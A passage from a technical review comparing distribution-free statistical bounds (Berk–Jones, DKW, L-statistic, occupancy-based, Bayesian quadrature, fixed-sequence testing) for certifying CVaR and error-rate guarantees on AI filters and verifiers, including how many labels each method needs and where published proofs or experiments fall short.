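For the average loss, a betting bound gave a guarantee of 0.055, lower than both guarantees in the table. Snell and colleagues applied it through the rule of Bates and colleagues, which avoids dividing δ among the thresholds but requires a loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold loosens. The loss in this experiment can do both, because loosening the threshold finds more true objects but also adds false ones, so the comparison favours the betting bound. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, with δ divided among the thresholds, gave 0.097, slightly worse than Berk–Jones.

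One Berk–Jones band supports guarantees on all four measures together, so the developer can decide which to report after seeing the labels. The guarantee on a measure is still lower when the threshold is chosen to minimize the bound on that measure. On GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled with emotions, choosing the threshold that minimized the bound on the average loss gave a CVaR guarantee of 0.700. Choosing the one that minimized the CVaR bound lowered this to 0.570, but raised the guaranteed average loss from 0.147 to 0.241. On MS-COCO, the two CVaR guarantees differed by only 0.019.

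### How often the guarantees failed

With δ = 0.05, a guarantee may fail in up to 50 of 1,000 trials. On MS-COCO, no method's CVaR guarantee ever failed, and no method's guarantee on the range of quantiles failed more than once. Some part of the true loss distribution crossed the Berk–Jones limit in 0.3% of the CVaR trials and the truncated limit in 0.5%.

Most of this caution comes from dividing δ among 500 thresholds. When Snell and colleagues fixed one threshold in advance in tests on GoEmotions and the image dataset CIFAR-100, the true distribution crossed the Berk–Jones limit in about 2% of trials and the two-sided truncated limit in just over 4%. The truncated band therefore failed almost as often as it was allowed to, so it could not be much narrower at every point for those datasets.

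Even so, the guarantee on the risk measure failed in at most 0.5% of those trials. A band fails if it is wrong at a single point, but the risk measure averages over many quantiles, so a small error at one of them rarely makes the average wrong.

### Why the guarantee was still twice the actual loss

The best CVaR guarantee on MS-COCO was 0.419, and the actual value was 0.207. Much of the gap arises because the bound assigns a loss of 1 to all photos that might be worse than any in the sample. This table shows the share of cases each method has to treat this way with 500 labels and δ = 0.05. The Berk–Jones values are again approximate.

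| Bound | One threshold | 500 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss alone | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Berk–Jones | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| DKW | 5.5% | 9.6% |

Each percentage point is a tenth of the worst 10% of cases, so it adds 0.1 to the CVaR bound. The 2.2 points in the truncated bound therefore contribute 0.22, more than half of the 0.419.

Requiring the bound to hold at every quantile from 0.9 up raises the truncated share from 1.8% to 2.2%. The correction for 500 thresholds has a larger effect, raising the share from 1.0% to 2.2%. Dividing δ by 500 is also more cautious than necessary, because it doesn't account for the overlap between thresholds. Neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same list of objects in most photos, so their bounds tend to fail on the same samples.

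The least realistic assumption is the loss of 1. If the system misses every object in a photo and lists nothing false, the loss is only 0.5. To reach 1, it would also have to list every kind of object that isn't there. A network that scores objects reasonably well will almost never do this, but the developer can't prove from 500 photos that it never happens. If the developer could prove that no loss exceeds 0.5, the contribution of the unseen cases would halve to 0.11, with no extra labels.

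More labels also reduce this contribution quickly. With Berk–Jones, the share of cases that could lie above the largest observed loss shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, which is faster than the 1/√n rate that Zollo and colleagues give for all bounds of this kind. Doubling the calibration set therefore nearly halves that share, whereas DKW needs four times as many labels to halve it.

### Fitting the band to the expected losses

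The Berk–Jones band gives every order statistic the same failure probability. The developer can instead choose any increasing limits L₁ to Lₙ, as long as all n beta-distributed shares stay above their limits simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. A limit affects the bound most where the next-larger loss is much higher, so a band designed for the losses the developer expects can give a tighter bound from the same number of labels.

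Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, search for such limits with a small neural network. They then lower all the limits by the same amount until an exact calculation confirms that the band is valid. The developer must not choose the limits using the same losses that go into the final bound, so the procedure in the paper's appendix uses one part of the sample to choose the limits and the other to compute the bound. The labels used to choose the limits offset some of the method's intended saving.

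They tested the method on a program that estimates how likely an online comment is to be toxic, using the squared error of the estimate as the loss. With 100 comments from one group, δ = 0.01 and β = 0.75, the bound on the CVaR was 0.912 with the Berk–Jones band, 0.864 with the truncated band and 0.855 with the optimised band. None of these bounds is much use, so 100 labels are not enough even with a fitted band. The optimised band still gave a good bound on the average loss, 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary Berk–Jones band and 0.50 for the truncated band.

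In another test, Deng and colleagues varied the number of labels used to choose among 50 versions of the program. They wanted to limit the average loss over four groups plus the largest difference between two group medians.

| | 100 labels per group | 200 labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| Berk–Jones bound | 0.421 | 0.318 |
| Optimised bound | 0.343 | 0.309 |
| Measured value | 0.204 | 0.202 |

With 100 labels per group, optimisation lowered the bound about three quarters as much as doubling the labels would have. With 200, it lowered the bound by only 0.009. Deng and colleagues expect the gaps between all these bounds to vanish as the sample grows, so the extra computation is worthwhile mainly for small samples.

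They also report DKW bounds of 1.276 and 1.292 for the same test, but these are a doubtful basis for comparison. Nearly all the excess comes from the difference in medians, yet a DKW band should be about as tight as a Berk–Jones band at the median. The bound also got slightly worse when the number of labels doubled. These results may be due to how they computed the DKW band rather than to the inequality itself.

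## Can approximate or newer methods manage with fewer labels?

The DKW, Berk–Jones and exact binomial bounds hold at any sample size, which is one reason they are wide. An approximate bound only has to hold in the limit of many labels, so it can be narrower. In the three-value example, a normal approximation gives a CVaR bound of 0.63 with 100 labels, while the truncated Berk–Jones bound takes 500 labels to get that low. But with 100 labels, the approximate bound falls below the true CVaR in 23% of samples instead of the intended 5%. Newer methods that allow for unseen losses keep much of the reduction in labels and fail far less often.

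### An approximate bound from the largest losses

Chen and colleagues start from the observed CVaR, which at β = 0.9 is the average of the largest tenth of the observed losses. This is an *L-statistic*, a weighted sum of the order statistics. Each loss in the top tenth has weight 10/n and the others have weight 0. In large samples the error of such a sum follows a bell curve, just as the error of an ordinary average does. The upper bound is therefore

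observed CVaR + z·σ̂/√n,

where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and σ̂ measures how much the contribution of a single label varies.

To calculate σ̂ for the CVaR, the developer replaces every loss below the observed VaR with the VaR, takes the standard deviation of the resulting n values, and divides it by 1 − β. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which divides the average excess over the VaR by 1 − β and adds the result to the VaR. Losses below the VaR count as zero excess, so their exact size doesn't matter.

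Suppose 500 labels include five severe replies and 55 offensive ones, matching the true proportions. The observed VaR is 0.5. After the raising step, 495 values are 0.5 and five are 1, so their standard deviation is 0.0497. Dividing by 0.1 gives σ̂ = 0.497. The margin is then 1.645 × 0.497/√500 = 0.037, and the bound is 0.587. For the same sample, the truncated Berk–Jones bound is 0.63 and the DKW bound is 0.82.

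The February 2025 version of the paper also gives a general variance formula for other weightings of the quantiles, but the formula includes only the ranks of the losses, not the losses themselves. It is correct only if the sorted losses are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so a developer should use the CVaR formula or rederive the general one.

The approximate L-statistic bound is lower than the DKW and Berk–Jones bounds for two reasons. First, it covers only the CVaR, while they cover every quantile at once, which a developer who only wants the CVaR doesn't need. Second, its failure probability approaches δ as the sample grows.

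The normal approximation also needs fewer labels because it estimates the spread from the observed losses alone, so it makes no allowance for cases worse than any in the sample. DKW and Berk–Jones assign the largest possible loss to cases that might be worse.

The standard error of the VaR depends on how densely the losses lie around the quantile, which is hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues estimate this standard error with the *bootstrap*. They redraw n losses from the sample with replacement, compute the VaR of the redrawn losses, repeat this many times, and measure how much the VaR varies.

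### A test with 6,000 calibration prompts

Chen and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection for testing whether language models generate toxic text. They used the language model Llama 2 7B to generate 40 replies to each prompt. After removing poor and near-duplicate replies, they kept at most 32 per prompt. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and 40% for testing.

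Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, rated these replies in place of human raters. The machine scores came from versions of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on biased samples of comments, which let them control how well the two sets of scores agreed. The rank correlation between them was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, and the filter needed fewer attempts per accepted reply when the correlation was higher.

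The experiments used δ = 0.05 and targets from 0.15 to 0.35 for the CVaR at levels β = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The average CVaR on the test prompts stayed below the target with all three methods. It was closest to the target with the L-statistic bound, which also needed the fewest attempts per accepted reply. The gap between target and realised CVaR widened with β for DKW and Berk–Jones, but hardly changed for the L-statistic bound.

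This is good evidence that the two older bounds are looser than necessary even with thousands of labels, but it is little evidence about how they perform with a few hundred. A set of 6,000 prompts contains about 600 cases from the worst tenth, while a set of 300 contains about 30. With fewer labels, both the saving over DKW and the error of the approximation would probably be larger, but the experiment used only one calibration size.

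The evidence on failures is also limited. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 15 random splits of the same prompts, or three for Berk–Jones because of its computing time. They report averages over the splits, which don't show how often a single split exceeded the target. Even if none of 15 independent trials had exceeded it, a failure rate of 18% would still be plausible.

Classifier scores are also easier to work with than human ratings, because a classifier scores on a fine scale and gives the same reply the same score every time. Human ratings vary between raters and often use only a few levels.

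### When the sample contains no severe reply

The three-value example shows how the approximation can fail with few labels. A sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no severe reply. If it also contains at least six offensive replies, the observed VaR and the five largest losses are all 0.5. Raising the smaller losses to the VaR then makes all 50 values equal, so σ̂ is zero and the bound is exactly 0.5, which is below the true CVaR of 0.55.

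This happens in 29% of samples of 50. Another 4.5% or so contain so few harmful replies of any kind that the bound is again too low. The nominal 95% bound therefore fails about 34% of the time. The next table gives failure rates for other sample sizes.

| Labels | Chance of no severe reply in the sample | Chance that the approximate bound is below the true CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 34% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |
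| 200 | 13% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 6% |
| 6,000 | under 0.01% | 6% |

The failure rate falls unevenly as labels are added, because the number of severe replies is a whole number. With 200 labels the bound fails mainly when there are no severe replies, and with 500 it usually fails when there are two or fewer. With 6,000 labels, the number Chen and colleagues used, the failure rate is 6.4%, close to the promised 5%.

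When the observed VaR is 0.5, the method amounts to the textbook interval for a proportion, applied to the share of severe replies. That interval has zero width if the sample contains no severe replies. With no severe replies in 50, the exact binomial upper bound on the share is still 5.8%, which gives a CVaR bound of 0.79.

The bootstrap can do even worse. A common version takes the 95th percentile of the redrawn CVaRs as the upper bound. If the sample contains no severe reply, no redraw can contain one, so the bound is at most 0.5. With 50 labels it fails in at least 61% of samples, and with 200 in at least 13%.

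The theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes that the loss varies continuously, but the marks here take only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Even so, these failures occur mainly because the sample misses the largest losses in the population. If the offensive replies had marks spread between 0.49 and 0.51 instead of exactly 0.5, a sample of 50 with no severe reply and six or more offensive ones would still give a bound of about 0.51 or 0.52.

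Even finely graded ratings wouldn't satisfy the assumption completely. The loss is exactly 0 for every prompt whose replies the filter withholds, so a strict filter produces many identical losses. This does little harm unless the share of prompts with any loss is close to 1 − β. In that case, a small sampling error determines whether the observed VaR is zero, and the bell curve describes the error in the CVaR poorly.

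### Counting where future losses will fall

In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) look for a bound nearly as tight as the L-statistic bound but that doesn't depend on large samples. They sort the n calibration losses, which divides the scale from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and ask how many of the next m losses will fall into each gap.

If no two losses tie, every possible set of counts of future losses in the gaps around the calibration losses is equally likely. For example, sorting two calibration losses and two future losses together gives one of six patterns, all equally likely because the four losses come from the same distribution. Each pattern corresponds to exactly one set of counts for the three gaps. The chance that both future losses lie above both calibration losses is therefore one in six, whatever the distribution.

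The method turns this into a bound by simulation. It draws a random set of counts, moves every future loss to the upper end of its gap, and computes the CVaR of the m losses. The upper end of the last gap is the largest possible loss. The method repeats these steps thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of the CVaRs as the bound for δ = 0.05.

The result covers only the next m cases, not all future ones. For example, 59 harmless labels support a long-run failure rate of 5%. For the next 100 replies, the same labels support only a limit of six failures, because a batch of 100 can by chance have a higher failure rate than the long-run rate. Shi and colleagues state their main theorem for the long-run risk, but the proof covers only the batch.

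They tested the method on three tasks, with 200 calibration cases, 500 test cases and 1,000 trials each. The target was a CVaR of 0.4 at level 0.8, with a nominal confidence of 90%. The loss was the share of true labels, such as objects in a photo or emotions in a comment, that the system missed. The gap in the next table is the average difference between the target and the CVaR on the test cases.

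| Task | L-statistic: trials that met the target | Occupancy-based: trials that met the target | Truncated Berk–Jones: gap | Occupancy-based: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gut polyps in medical images | 84.4% | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.120 |
| Objects in MS-COCO photos | 84.1% | 95.9% | 0.325 | 0.082 |
| Emotions in online comments | 84.4% | 92.5% | 0.336 | 0.139 |

On MS-COCO, the occupancy-based method listed an average of 3.3 objects per photo, compared with 6.8 for Berk–Jones, while still meeting the target often enough. Shi and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set and report that their method kept the required coverage with a smaller gap than Berk–Jones at every size tested.

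The L-statistic bound did somewhat better in this test than its coverage suggests. Shi and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the CVaR of the 500 test cases was at most 0.4, but the bound applies to the long-run CVaR, and the CVaR of the test cases has its own sampling error. By the normal approximation, a bound that covered the long-run CVaR exactly 90% of the time would cover the CVaR of 500 test cases only about 86% of the time. That sampling error explains about four of the six missing percentage points, and the small calibration set explains the other two or so.

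The Berk–Jones results also look more cautious than they need to be. A gap of 0.325 means that the realised CVaR on MS-COCO was only 0.075. A system would have that CVaR if it missed half the objects in 3% of photos and none in the rest. With six such photos among 200 labelled ones, the truncated Berk–Jones bound for a single threshold would be about 0.22, well below the target of 0.4. The bound gets close to the target if the developer divides δ among 500 thresholds, as Snell and colleagues did.

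The occupancy-based method avoids that division because it relies on the loss moving in one direction as the threshold changes. A developer could use Berk–Jones in the same way, so part of the improvement from 0.325 to 0.082 probably doesn't come from the new bound.

### Random weights instead of counts

As the future batch grows, the counts become shares of the whole population. These n + 1 shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, like the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at n random points.

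Snell and Griffiths derived these random weights earlier in a different way, using *Bayesian quadrature*, which estimates an area from a few points while tracking the uncertainty about the rest. The average loss is the area under the curve of loss quantiles, and the calibration losses are points on that curve. The heights of these points are known, but their horizontal positions are not, and the broken stick describes where they might be.

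For the average loss, the method multiplies each weight by the loss at the upper end of its gap and adds up the results:

L⁺ = U₁Z₁ + … + UₙZₙ + Uₙ₊₁ × 1,

where Z₁ to Zₙ are the sorted losses and U₁ to Uₙ₊₁ are the random weights. The 95th percentile of L⁺ is the upper bound. Its average is the left side of the rule for conformal risk control, so that older rule uses the middle of the same distribution and ignores its spread.

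For yes/no losses, the 95th percentile equals the exact binomial bound. With k failures, k + 1 of the n + 1 weights belong to a loss of 1, and their sum follows the beta distribution that gives the Clopper–Pearson formula. The method helps more when losses can be partial. In the three-value example with 500 labels, it bounds the average loss at about 0.081, compared with 0.087 for the betting bound with its stake of 0.5 and 0.120 for Hoeffding.

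The bootstrap lacks this last term. Even if a sample of 50 contains no severe reply, one random weight still goes to a loss of 1. If six or more replies in such a sample are offensive, applying these weights to the CVaR gives a bound of about 0.79, while the bootstrap gives at most 0.5.

In the MS-COCO test described earlier, the risk exceeded the target in 5.11% of splits with Snell and Griffiths's bound, close to the intended 5%. The method listed an average of 3.04 objects per photo, closer to conformal risk control's 2.93 than to the 3.57 with Hoeffding's bound.

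With only ten labels, the bound was much more cautious. In a simulation with a target of 0.4, the risk exceeded the target in 0.11% of trials and averaged 0.176. One of the eleven weights always belongs to a loss of 1, which adds about 0.09 to L⁺ on average. Losses near 1 were rare in the simulation, because each loss was the average of four yes/no results.

### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee behind an ordinary confidence bound concerns how often the procedure would give a valid bound over many calibration sets. Snell and Griffiths instead want to say that, given the losses in the developer's one calibration set, the risk is below the bound with 95% probability. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes's example of an astronaut who cares about the reliability of their own spacecraft, not that of an imaginary population of similar ones.

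A statement of that kind normally depends on what the developer believed beforehand. Snell and Griffiths say that theirs holds for any prior belief consistent with the data. Their argument also assumes that the sizes of the observed losses give no information about where those losses rank in the population.

Strong prior beliefs violate this condition. Suppose a developer has seen many similar chatbots and is almost certain that this one fails once in five replies. They would attribute 59 harmless labels to luck, and would not be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 5%. The Bayesian reading suits someone with very vague prior beliefs. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) derives essentially the same weights from one such vague prior and one additional case with the largest possible loss.

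Lou and Luo write that the two readings of the 95% coincide when the calibration data match later use. That is true for yes/no losses, where the bound is the exact binomial one, but not quite true for the CVaR. The broken stick describes the shares averaged over all calibration sets, but the bound combines it with the losses of one set. If that set contains unusually few high losses, more of the population lies above them than the broken stick suggests.

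For example, suppose 5.2% of replies are severe, 4.8% are offensive and the rest are harmless. The harmful replies are then exactly the worst tenth, and the true CVaR at 0.9 is 0.76. The developer has 200 labels and uses δ = 0.05. The bound is too low whenever the sample contains five or fewer severe replies, which happens 4.9% of the time. It is also too low in some samples with six severe replies but unusually few offensive ones, such as four. Together, these cases push the failure rate above the 5% that δ allows.

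The occupancy-based method gives nearly the same bound for a very large batch, so the example contradicts its theorem too. The proof treats the counts as independent of the calibration losses. The excess in this example is probably only a few percentage points, and it depends on the harmful share being almost exactly 1 − β. That is much smaller than the 34% failure rate of the normal approximation with 50 labels. But a developer who needs a strict guarantee on the CVaR should use a truncated Berk–Jones bound, or an exact binomial bound where the losses allow it.

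### Bayesian quadrature for tail risks

*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Kazemi Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends Bayesian quadrature to *spectral risks*, which give the worse quantiles at least as much weight as the better ones. The average and the CVaR are both spectral risks. For the CVaR at 0.9, the method breaks the stick as before but counts only the part above the 90% mark.

In the three-value example, the spectral bound on CVaR is about 0.73 with 100 labels and 0.60 with 500, when the sample frequencies match the true ones. The exact binomial bound gives the same values but, unlike the spectral bound, it requires choosing t and an excess loss that takes only two values.

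The printed guarantee is only that the selected threshold meets the target with high probability over the random draws of the *simulation*. With 5,000 draws and an error probability of 0.001, simulation noise is a minor concern. The developer's main risk is an unlucky calibration set, which the theorem's probability doesn't cover.

The proof in *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* deals with this risk by assuming that the draws use the calibration losses' true positions in the population. The developer doesn't know those positions, so the program simulates them. The last step of the proof then requires only that some of the simulated values be below the target. By that reasoning, 50 harmless labels would prove with certainty that the failure rate is below 1%, because 39% of the simulated values are below 0.01. The method itself is more sensible, since it requires 95% of the simulated values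 to meet the target, as Snell and Griffiths do.

The supplement also has results for several calibration sizes on ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 categories. The system lists possible categories for each photo, and the loss is 1 if the list omits the correct one. The next table shows the average number of categories listed for a target of 0.10, using one of the study's three scoring rules. The "mixed risk" is 95% average loss and 5% CVaR at 0.9.

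| Method | 256 labels | 1,000 labels | 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction (guarantee on average only) | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Bayesian quadrature, average loss | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Rule of Bates and colleagues | 33.0 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Bayesian quadrature, mixed risk | 14.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 |

For the average loss, Bayesian quadrature with 256 labels did as well as the rule of Bates and colleagues with 5,000. With a yes/no loss, the gain comes from effectively using the exact binomial bound, so a developer can get the same gain without simulation.

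The lists are larger for the mixed risk mostly because its target is stricter. For a miss rate p of up to 10%, the CVaR at 0.9 of a yes/no loss is 10p, so the mixed risk is 0.95p + 0.05 × 10p, or 1.45p. Keeping the mixed risk below 0.10 therefore requires a miss rate below 6.9%. Because the loss is yes/no, these results don't show how well the method handles losses of different severity, where a tail measure would be most useful.

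At a target of 0.01, no method can give a 95% guarantee with 256 labels, because the minimum is 299. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* reports that lists in this case contain 990 of the 1,000 categories on average.

### When the calibration data don't match later use

These newer methods all still assume that calibration cases and later cases come from the same distribution. Lou and Luo tested Bayesian quadrature when the two distributions differed. The unweighted method exceeded its target more often as the calibration set grew, because more labels reduced the uncertainty in its estimate for the calibration distribution, not for the distribution of later cases.

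Their version gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the later ones. This makes the labels count for less. With weights w₁ to wₙ, the effective number of labels is about

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Suppose 50 of 500 labelled prompts need ten times the weight of the others because users send prompts of that kind much more often after release. The effective number of labels is then 950²/5,450, or about 166. The developer also has to estimate the weights, and Lou and Luo's guarantee becomes looser as the error in them grows. If people would rate the same kind of prompt differently after release, the guarantee loosens further, and the developer cannot estimate by how much without new labels.

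## How many more labels does choosing a threshold or covering several groups take?

Under the zero-failure rule, 59 labels with no failures support a 5% limit on the failure rate, but only if the developer chose the system before seeing the labels. Suppose the developer labels 59 replies from each of 20 system prompts and releases a prompt whose replies show no failures. If every prompt fails in 5% of cases, each has a 4.8% chance of showing no failures, just within δ = 0.05. But the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 63%, and the developer would then wrongly promise a failure rate below 5% for that prompt.

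Choosing the cut-off of a filter raises the same problem in a milder form, because neighbouring cut-offs release mostly the same replies.

### The price of dividing δ

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, also called a union bound. The developer divides δ by the number of candidates and uses the result to compute each bound. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most the sum of their separate chances, which is δ. This works for any set of candidates and any way of choosing among them.

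With 500 candidates and δ = 0.05, each bound gets 0.0001. The label counts for Hoeffding, DKW and relative-entropy bounds are proportional to ln(1/δ), which rises from 3.0 to 9.2, so the same margin takes about three times the labels. The zero-failure count triples as well:

| Candidates | δ for each | Labels for the same Hoeffding or DKW margin | Clean labels for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1× | 59 |
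| 20 | 0.0025 | 2× | 117 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 2.5× | 149 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 3.1× | 180 |
| 5,000 | 0.00001 | 3.8× | 225 |

The first 20 candidates double the number of clean labels required, but going from 500 candidates to 5,000 adds only 45. A developer who already applies the correction therefore saves few labels by making a fine grid somewhat coarser.

A factor of three can still decide whether a cut-off passes. In the opening example, 500 labels gave Hoeffding bounds of 0.065 and 0.085 at the cut-offs 0.2 and 0.4, both under the target of 0.10. Dividing δ among 500 cut-offs would have raised the bounds to 0.106 and 0.126, and both cut-offs would have failed.

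### Choosing without dividing δ

Bates and colleagues' rule already uses the full δ at every cut-off, but it works only if loosening the filter never lowers the risk.

*Fixed-sequence testing*, which Learn then Test includes, keeps the full δ without that assumption. The developer orders the candidates before seeing the labels, tests them one by one, and stops at the first failure. As with the rule of Bates and colleagues, a bad candidate can be approved only if the earliest bad one passes its test, which has a chance of at most δ. This bound no longer holds if the developer continues after a failure. If the order is poor, a candidate near the start can fail and prevent all later ones from being tested.

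A developer with no good order in mind can choose λ with one set of labels, by any method, and then test only that λ on fresh labels with the full δ. At δ = 0.05, splitting 500 labels in half gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.077 on the second half, compared with 0.096 for testing 500 candidates on all 500 labels. The two approaches give equal margins at 20 candidates, and the split gives a smaller margin when there are more. If the selected λ fails, however, the developer has no second choice. The developer can reduce this risk by using the first half to put several candidates in order and then testing them in that order on the second half.

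Some choices need no labels. For instance, the developer can place candidate cut-offs at chosen quantiles of the machine scores, because unlabelled replies have scores too.

### Fixed order against a union bound

Basu's study of assistants that answer from stored responses measures how much it helps to take the cut-offs in order. He compared nine kinds of bound, all with 100 cut-offs and δ = 0.10. Raising the cut-off cannot increase the share of requests that get a wrong stored answer, so it is natural to go from strict to loose.

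His best-known label counts come from a formula and use no data. For a target of 10%, he calculated that Hoeffding's margin alone falls below 0.10 at about 120 labels with fixed-order testing and about 350 with a union bound. The calculation assumes that the labels contain no wrong stored answer at the strictest useful cut-off.

The other counts come from an experiment in which Basu repeatedly drew smaller calibration sets, 20 at each of several sizes, from the 549 labelled requests of MASSIVE, a collection of commands to voice assistants. Fixed-order testing first approved a cut-off at 150 labels, which let the assistant answer 62% of requests from storage. The union bound needed 400 labels, and the assistant could then answer 58% from storage. These results agree with the formula, but Basu tried no sizes between 100 and 150 or between 300 and 400, so they don't show exactly where in those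 ranges a cut-off is first approved.

The share jumps from zero to about 60% because many cut-offs produce almost no wrong answers. These all pass as soon as the margin drops below the target.

Both pairs of numbers depend on Hoeffding's bound. With the exact binomial bound and no wrong answers, a 10% target at δ = 0.10 takes 22 labels in a fixed order and 66 with a union bound over 100 cut-offs. Basu's rule of thumb, to collect about 120 verified examples, is therefore much higher than necessary for yes/no losses. With all 549 labels, the share of requests that the assistant could answer from storage was:

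| Method | Target 1% | Target 5% | Target 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, union bound | none | none | 73.8% |
| Hoeffding, fixed order | none | 51.5% | 94.0% |
| Exact binomial, fixed order | 48.5% | 83.9% | 100% |

At the 5% target, changing the correction made a guarantee possible, and changing the bound then added another 32 percentage points. The 10% target is easy to meet because the classifier was wrong on only 9% of the test requests even when the assistant answered all of them.

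The results were much worse on NyayaBench v2, where the classifier got 44% of requests wrong and Basu had only 134 calibration labels. Nine of ten methods certified nothing at targets of 1% and 2%, and six certified nothing at 5%. At 10%, six methods certified something, but the best let the assistant answer only 18.5% of requests. Basu writes that no Hoeffding-type bound succeeded at 10%, yet his results list 3.4% for Hoeffding in a fixed order. That result is plausible, because the margin with 134 labels is 0.093, so a cut-off with no wrong answers would just meet the 10% target.

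The method that did certify something at the 1% target was a PAC-Bayes bound that uses information from MASSIVE. It also certified cut-offs at the 10% target with 15 labels. Neither result can be a valid guarantee at δ = 0.10, because even with no errors in the sample, a 1% limit requires 230 labels and a 10% limit requires 22.

### When only accepted answers count

Basu limits the share of *all* requests that get a wrong stored answer, so every labelled request counts, including those the assistant passed on to a language model. A user may care more about how often the stored answers they receive are wrong, and the requests that were passed on don't help estimate that.

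If a filter accepts 20% of replies, a sample of 500 labeled replies will contain about 100 accepted ones. With an observed failure rate of 2%, the exact binomial upper bound is 6.2% for 100 accepted replies, compared with 3.4% for 500. Meeting a 5% limit on the failure rate takes at least 59 accepted replies with no failures, which requires 295 labels on average. Because the number accepted varies from sample to sample, the developer would need about 355 labels for a 95% chance of getting at least 59 accepted replies.

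Restating the limit as a share of all prompts doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. If the filter accepts 20% of replies, a 5% error rate among them is 1% of all prompts, and a 1% limit needs 299 clean labels. But a developer who has already fixed the cut-off can run the filter first and label only the replies it accepts, so 59 clean labels are enough. Until they fix the cut-off, they need labels for every reply that the loosest candidate cut-off would accept.

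The error rate among accepted answers can also fall as the filter loosens. If two of the 10 highest-scoring answers are wrong and the next 10 are all right, accepting 20 answers instead of 10 lowers the error rate from 20% to 10%. The rule of Bates and colleagues is therefore unproven for limits on this error rate.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that the difficulty arises even for a guarantee that only holds on average. They examined a published rule that takes the loosest cut-off at which the number of errors plus one is at most 20% of the accepted answers. For a distribution they constructed, with 25 calibration examples, an exact calculation gives an error rate of 20.8% among accepted answers, slightly above the 20% target.

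Their own method starts from a cut-off that one set of labels has shown to be safe, then uses a different set to extend it slightly. On three question-answering datasets, they used 902 to 3,834 labels to certify the starting point and another 644 to 2,738 to extend it. On commonsense multiple-choice questions with a 20% target, a 32-billion-parameter model could answer 67% of questions at the starting point and 78% after the extension. The realised error was only 7.8%.

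On trivia questions, the same approach established a safe starting point in only 2 of 100 repetitions with 3,486 certification labels and a 7-billion-parameter model that got 45% of the questions right. The method has to show that accepted errors are below the target, and it measures the margin as a share of all questions. If a filter accepts 5% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, a 20% target leaves a margin of half a percentage point, which sampling error easily exceeds.

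Wang and colleagues also ran two versions of Learn then Test, and both let the model answer more questions than the extended method did in 51 of 60 settings. Learn then Test also gives the stronger guarantee, which is a good reason for a developer to prefer it. Its guarantee covers the one cut-off that the developer deploys, while the extended method's guarantee is an average over calibration sets.

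### Verifiers with 67 to 158 labels

A verifier is a score that predicts whether a language model's answer is right. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested how useful guarantees for verifiers are when labels are scarce. It used school mathematics problems and seven open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model had between 67 and 158 calibration problems, about as many as an expert might grade by hand. Attempts at the same problem aren't independent, so only one per problem counted.

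His standard rule sorts the answers by verifier score and tests up to 20 sizes of the accepted set with the exact binomial bound. It divides δ = 0.10 among the sizes and keeps the largest set that passes. For a 10% error target, the rule needs at least 51 accepted answers with no errors, while testing one fixed size would need 22. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, the rule needs about 195 accepted answers, more than any of the calibration sets contained.

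Because the models' error rates ranged from 9% to 64%, Balaji set most targets relative to them. He then redrew the calibration set 1,000 times for each of 21 combinations of a model and a verifier. When the target equalled the model's own error rate, which accepting every answer would meet, the rule approved a cut-off in 33% of draws on average, with a range of 2% to 96% across combinations. When the target was three quarters of the error rate, the average fell to 10%, and the rate was at most 10% in 15 of the combinations. At a fixed target of 5%, the rule almost never approved a cut-off.

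One of the most accurate models, for example, had an error rate of about 9% and 74 calibration problems. To confirm that rate, the rule needed 58 accepted answers with no errors. About seven of the 74 answers were wrong, so the verifier would have had to rank all of them in the bottom 16. A better model makes fewer errors, but a target below its error rate is also stricter and needs more labels.

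δ limits how often a rule fails across all calibration sets, including those where it approves no cut-off and so can't fail. If a rule approves a cut-off in only 5% of draws, every one of those approvals could be wrong and the rule would still satisfy δ = 0.10. In one of Balaji's simulations, with 154 labels and a target of 8%, the standard rule approved a cut-off in 0.5% of draws, and 52% of those cut-offs had a true error above the target, typically near 9%. Still, a developer who gets an approval from a rule that rarely gives one should trust it less than the stated 90% confidence suggests.

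A tighter bound would not have solved this. Balaji replaced the exact binomial bound with a Hoeffding–Bentkus bound and with a betting bound, and neither accepted more answers than the exact bound in any of the 21 combinations. On average, the exact bound accepted 21% of answers, Hoeffding–Bentkus 16% and betting 9%. Balaji tested only these two alternatives, but theory supports the result, since no other non-randomised test of a yes/no error rate has more power at the same δ.

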